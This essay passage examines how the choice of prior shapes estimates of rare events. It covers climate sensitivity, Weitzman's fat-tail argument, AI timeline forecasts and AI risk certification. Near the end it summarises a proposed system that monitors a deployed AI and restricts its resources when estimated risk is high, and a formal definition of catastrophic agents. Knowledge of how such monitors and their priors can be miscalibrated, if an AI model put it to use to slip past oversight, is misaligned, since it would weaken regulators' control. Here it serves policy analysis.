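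In *Constraining climate forecasts*, Frame, Booth and colleagues (2005) examined how researchers' prior assumptions affect estimates of climate sensitivity. They favoured a prior that is uniform in whichever quantity the researcher wants to forecast, so a researcher estimating climate sensitivity would use a uniform prior on it. Like a reference prior, this prior depends on the quantity of interest.

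With a uniform prior on S, Frame and colleagues' 5–95% range reached 11.6°C. In a 2014 correction, they raised that figure to 14.5°C. They had used a histogram of random samples where they should have used a likelihood, and had also misread the period covered by some ocean data. They thanked Nicholas Lewis, an independent researcher, for pointing out the error, and maintained that the paper's main conclusion about the importance of priors still stood.

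The climate scientist James Annan agreed with that conclusion. *Comment on Frame et al* (2006), on julesandjames, the blog he shares with Julia Hargreaves, praises the demonstration that the same evidence can support quite different conclusions because of "fairly arbitrary choices". Annan and Hargreaves objected to making the uniform prior on S the standard choice.

A simplified calculation illustrates their concern. Suppose that the only evidence is an estimate of 1.30 for f, with a standard error of 0.44, and that F is exactly 4. The table gives the probability that S exceeds 6°C under two priors, for three upper limits on S.

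| Highest S allowed | Prior uniform in f | Prior uniform in S |
|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 5.6% | 23% |
| 20°C | 6.9% | 35% |
| 100°C | 7.3% | 54% |

Because the evidence here is a measurement of f with a fixed error, the Jeffreys prior is uniform in f. The result under this prior hardly depends on the upper limit set for S. The result under a uniform prior on S depends on it heavily, and the probability that S exceeds 6°C approaches 1 as the limit rises. With a limit of 20°C, the uniform prior on S gives a 70% probability to values above 6°C before considering the evidence.

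In a full critique published in 2011, Annan and Hargreaves judged the uniform prior unacceptable. They observed in their abstract, which Curry (2011) reproduces in *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity*, that most of the recent estimates gave climate sensitivity a more than 5% probability of exceeding 6°C. With assumptions they considered reasonable, the 95% upper limit fell to about 4°C and, in their words as quoted by Skeptical Science, the "long fat tail" "simply disappears".

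In *An objective Bayesian improved approach for applying optimal fingerprint techniques to estimate climate sensitivity* (2013), Lewis reanalysed an earlier study whose 90% range for S was 2.1–8.9°C. With an objective prior, chosen by a formal rule, and other changes of method, the range became 2.0–3.6°C. After adding unused data and revising the design, Lewis preferred a range of 1.2–2.2°C, which widened to 1.0–3.0°C when he included further uncertainties. The objective prior therefore only partly explains the lower figures. In a 2014 Climate Audit post, *Paper justifying AR4’s use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity*, Lewis argued that using a uniform prior on S doesn't answer the question Frame and a co-author had posed, which was what someone with no prior knowledge of S could learn about it from the data.

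Lewis agreed with Annan and Hargreaves about which prior to reject, but wanted to replace it using a rule, while they wanted to use defensible judgements. Some researchers were also using priors without knowing it. *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2020) shows that many informal estimates are equivalent to Bayesian ones with an unstated prior, which often has odd properties.

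In the largest attempt at a common answer, Sherwood and colleagues (2020) combined evidence from physical processes, recent warming and ancient climates. Their main calculation used a uniform prior on feedback and gave a 5–95% range of 2.3–4.7°C for S. Switching to a uniform prior on S raised the upper end to 5.7°C. The difference is still large for anyone planning for the worst case, but it is much smaller than those in the simplified table because several kinds of evidence limited the high values.

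In *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*, two members of that team, Marvel and Webb (2025), examine where the team's judgements entered its estimate. In their last ice age example, the same uniform prior on feedback gives S a 5–95% range of 1.2–3.7°C under one published account of the temperatures and heating at the time, and 2.6–4.7°C under another. They then let feedback change with the background climate, which adds a second unknown. With uniform priors on both unknowns, the posterior puts considerable weight on an unstable climate, which few scientists would find credible. Informative priors remove most of the problem.

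Marvel and Webb recommend asking experts for their priors and recording them openly, because previous assessments did not always make clear how they handled disagreements among experts. They do not propose a better formal rule. John Eyre, in his *Review of “Towards robust community assessments of the Earth’s climate sensitivity”* (2024), urged them to describe their analysis in objective rather than subjective terms, and noted that the equations and results would not change. If the same calculation can be described either way, calling it objective gives a regulator no reason to trust the result.

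### Weitzman and the unknown scale

The economist Martin Weitzman found a more extreme effect of a default prior in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). The unknown quantity in his model is a *scale parameter*, which measures how widely outcomes spread around their average.

Suppose future outcomes follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. If s is known, extreme outcomes are very rare. If people must estimate s, they might start with a prior proportional to s^(−k), which keeps its form when the units change. With k = 1, this is the Jeffreys prior for a scale parameter. After n observations, the likelihood falls like s^(−n) when s is large, so the posterior falls like s^(−(n+k)). More data make the posterior fall faster, but its tail remains a power law.

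Averaging the bell curve over this posterior gives a distribution with a much heavier tail. If s is known, the chance that the next outcome lies more than ten standard deviations above the average is about 10⁻²³. If the average is known but s is estimated from ten observations with the 1/s prior, the chance that the next outcome lies more than ten estimated standard deviations above the average is about 10⁻⁶.

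Weitzman then asks how much people today should give up to have one more unit of consumption in the future. Let Y be the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's. In a standard economic model, the value of an extra unit is proportional to e^(−ηY), where η measures aversion to risk. For a bell curve with mean μ, the average of this is

e^(−ημ + η²s²/2).

This has to be averaged again over the posterior for s. The result is infinite, because the exponential eventually grows faster than any power of s can fall. For example, with η = 2, k = 1 and n = 10, the posterior weight falls by a factor of roughly 50 million as s goes from 1 to 5, but e^(η²s²/2) rises from about 7 to about 5 × 10²¹. The infinite result apparently implies that people should sacrifice almost everything to guard against a catastrophe, however much they learn.

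William Nordhaus gave the best-known reply in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). The infinite answer requires both a heavy tail and a value of consumption that rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The answer becomes finite if there is a limit to what people would give up to avoid ruin. Weitzman had considered such a limit, based on what people pay to reduce their own risk of death, but pointed out that the answer then depends on where the limit is.

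Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the model, and nobody should set policy by it. But Weitzman's warning about priors still holds, because a standard prior on a scale can determine how heavy the tail is, and a finite record of ordinary outcomes does not change the tail's form. A certificate that states only a probability of harm avoids infinite values, but a regulator who wanted an expected loss would have to deal with them.

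### Priors for AI timelines

AI forecasters have also tried default priors. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) asked when someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. Davidson counted each year since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field began, as a failed trial. Laplace's rule then gave a 20% probability of AGI by the end of 2036.

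Davidson rejected this figure because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years. The ten-year figure also changed with the length of a trial.

The replacement has four inputs: the date when serious efforts began, the definition of a trial, the probability that the first trial succeeds, and a number of imaginary successes v that controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. If the first trial has a probability of 1/N, then after n failures the next one has a probability of

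1 / (N + n/v).

Davidson favoured a probability of 1/300 for the first year, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. This was based on comparisons with other ambitious technologies that a scientific field was trying to build and with inventions that transformed work. With v = 1, the 64 failed years lower the annual probability only from 1/300 to 1/364, and the probability of AGI by 2036 is 4%. Counting researchers' working years as trials raises the 2036 figure to 8%, and counting growth in computing power raises it to 15%. Davidson's central estimate, a weighted mixture of these, was 8%, and plausible assumptions gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

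Davidson acknowledges that this takes "highly subjective judgments", sets the weights by intuition, and invites readers to enter their own. The estimates also leave out any evidence about how close AI systems already were to AGI, so they were a starting point in 2021 and are not a forecast for today. They are still useful for showing how much the result depends on the first-trial probability. In the running case, 100 years without the event would barely change a first-year probability of one in a million.

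Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, published by the research group Epoch, try to remove the dependence on the definition of a trial. In their example of a region with no earthquakes for a decade, Laplace's rule gives a 67% probability that the next decade will also be quiet if a trial is a decade, and 52% if a trial is a year. Sevilla and Erdil instead model events as arriving at a constant rate and, like Jaynes, choose the 1/λ prior because it stays the same when the unit of time changes. After S events in a period T, the probability of no events in a further period t is then

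(1 + t/T)^(−S).

When no events are on record, the formula gives a probability of 1 that none will ever happen, which they call absurd. They fix this by adding one imaginary event, and recommend (1 + t/T)^(−1). They also derive this formula by dividing time into ever smaller trials under Laplace's rule, and by using a simplified form of Solomonoff's method. For the earthquakes, this formula gives 50%.

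Adding an imaginary event multiplies the 1/λ prior by λ, which makes it constant. For an event that has never happened, the time-invariant rule is therefore the same as a uniform prior on the rate. In the running case, it gives a 0.99% probability of harm next year.

Invariance doesn't single out this answer either, because the posterior from any power of λ is the same whether the assessor measures time in days or years. The Jeffreys prior, λ^(−1/2), is one such power, and it gives a probability of harm of 0.50%. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule gives poor guidance when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is short, as is the case for most claims about catastrophic AI harm.

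The rule does better with events that have happened before. From a record of three large earthquakes in Chile, it gives a 62% probability of another before 2030, while Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 76%. From a record of 14, they give 56% and 60%.

### AI risk models in 2025 and 2026

More recent work on AI risk has not settled on a default prior, and its starting points differ greatly. Betschinske and colleagues start from a uniform prior, Salako and Muhammad from partial beliefs, and Bengio and colleagues from a broad, neutral prior. Two papers from November 2026 leave even more of the choice to their users.

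Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, describe a system that would monitor a deployed AI, continually estimate its risk, and restrict its data, hardware or models when the risk is too high. The system represents the risk from each of these three sources with hidden variables, which it updates as the AI interacts with its surroundings. Each source needs a prior before deployment. Banerjee and Raju compare setting this prior to rating a film, where a board assesses the content without predicting how any particular viewer will react. For a dataset, the assessor would consider factors such as its origin, quality and harmful content.

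They let the method vary between applications, and require only that the dataset prior express the dataset's *relative* expected risk. This may be enough to decide which of two datasets deserves more scrutiny, but a ranking isn't enough to tell whether a harm rate is 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁶. Their risk ratings run from 0 to 1, but are not probabilities of harm until someone specifies the harm and calibrates the scale. The paper's safety guarantees also depend on calibrated estimates of how often the system will exceed its risk budget. Developers could check that calibration against incidents for ordinary faults, but would again have to rely on the prior for catastrophes.

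Banerjee and Raju also describe work by Dixon that uses a large language model for approximate Bayesian updating. The starting beliefs in such a system would presumably come partly from the model's training, and nobody would have written them down as a prior. An auditor would therefore find it harder to ask for the reasons behind them than for the reasons behind Davidson's four inputs.

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use a prior over how the world works, its current state and what people want. They take this prior to express the uncertainty of the AI agent's designer or some third party. Many researchers instead treat such a prior as the agent's own beliefs. Marklund and colleagues reject this for safety analysis because the designer usually builds those beliefs into the agent, which makes them part of what needs evaluating.

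The choice of prior affects which agents count as catastrophic. The paper measures an agent's expected performance on a scale between the value of not deploying it and the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as a world with its contents arranged at random. An agent that does badly enough undoes much of what people have built. The agent's performance and both ends of the scale are averages over the prior, so a developer and a regulator with different priors could disagree about whether the same agent design is catastrophic.

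The unrelated course of events also reintroduces dependence on the programming language, because Marklund and colleagues define it as the one whose probability distribution has the shortest program. They say that the exact choice is unimportant as long as the distribution is very simple. Their two examples, in Python, are a distribution that gives all states equal probability and one that always produces the same easily described state. If every state has the same expected value under the prior, the two distributions have the same value too. Otherwise their values may differ, and the scale of catastrophe would then depend on the programming language.

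Their answer to whose prior it is seems right for a regulator, who could act as the third party and supply a prior the developer can't adjust, although the prior would then belong to the regulator.

### Would an agreed convention be enough?

A regulator could end the disagreement by requiring every developer to use the same prior. Every assessor would then compute the same number, which would be impersonal in the sense that it came from a rule rather than the assessor's own judgment.

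Different priors for rare harms can lead to very different conclusions, so the choice between them is not arbitrary like the choice of which side of the road to drive on. In the running case, a uniform prior gives the service a 0.01% chance of meeting its limit, and a log-uniform prior with a cutoff at 10⁻¹² gives it 62%. A committee that adopts the uniform prior has in effect decided that no developer can get a licence from operating experience alone, while one that adopts the log-uniform prior has given new services the benefit of the doubt. Every certificate the committee issued would therefore depend on its members' opinions about who should bear the risk of a mistake.

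The committee could defend its choice on those grounds, as it would defend a speed limit, and the public could argue with it. It could also follow Sherwood and colleagues and require results under a stated alternative prior next to the main figure. For an ordinary fault with plenty of data, the two figures would be nearly the same and the convention would do little harm. For a catastrophe, a certificate showing 0.01% next to 62% would at least make clear that the main figure came from the committee's choice of prior.
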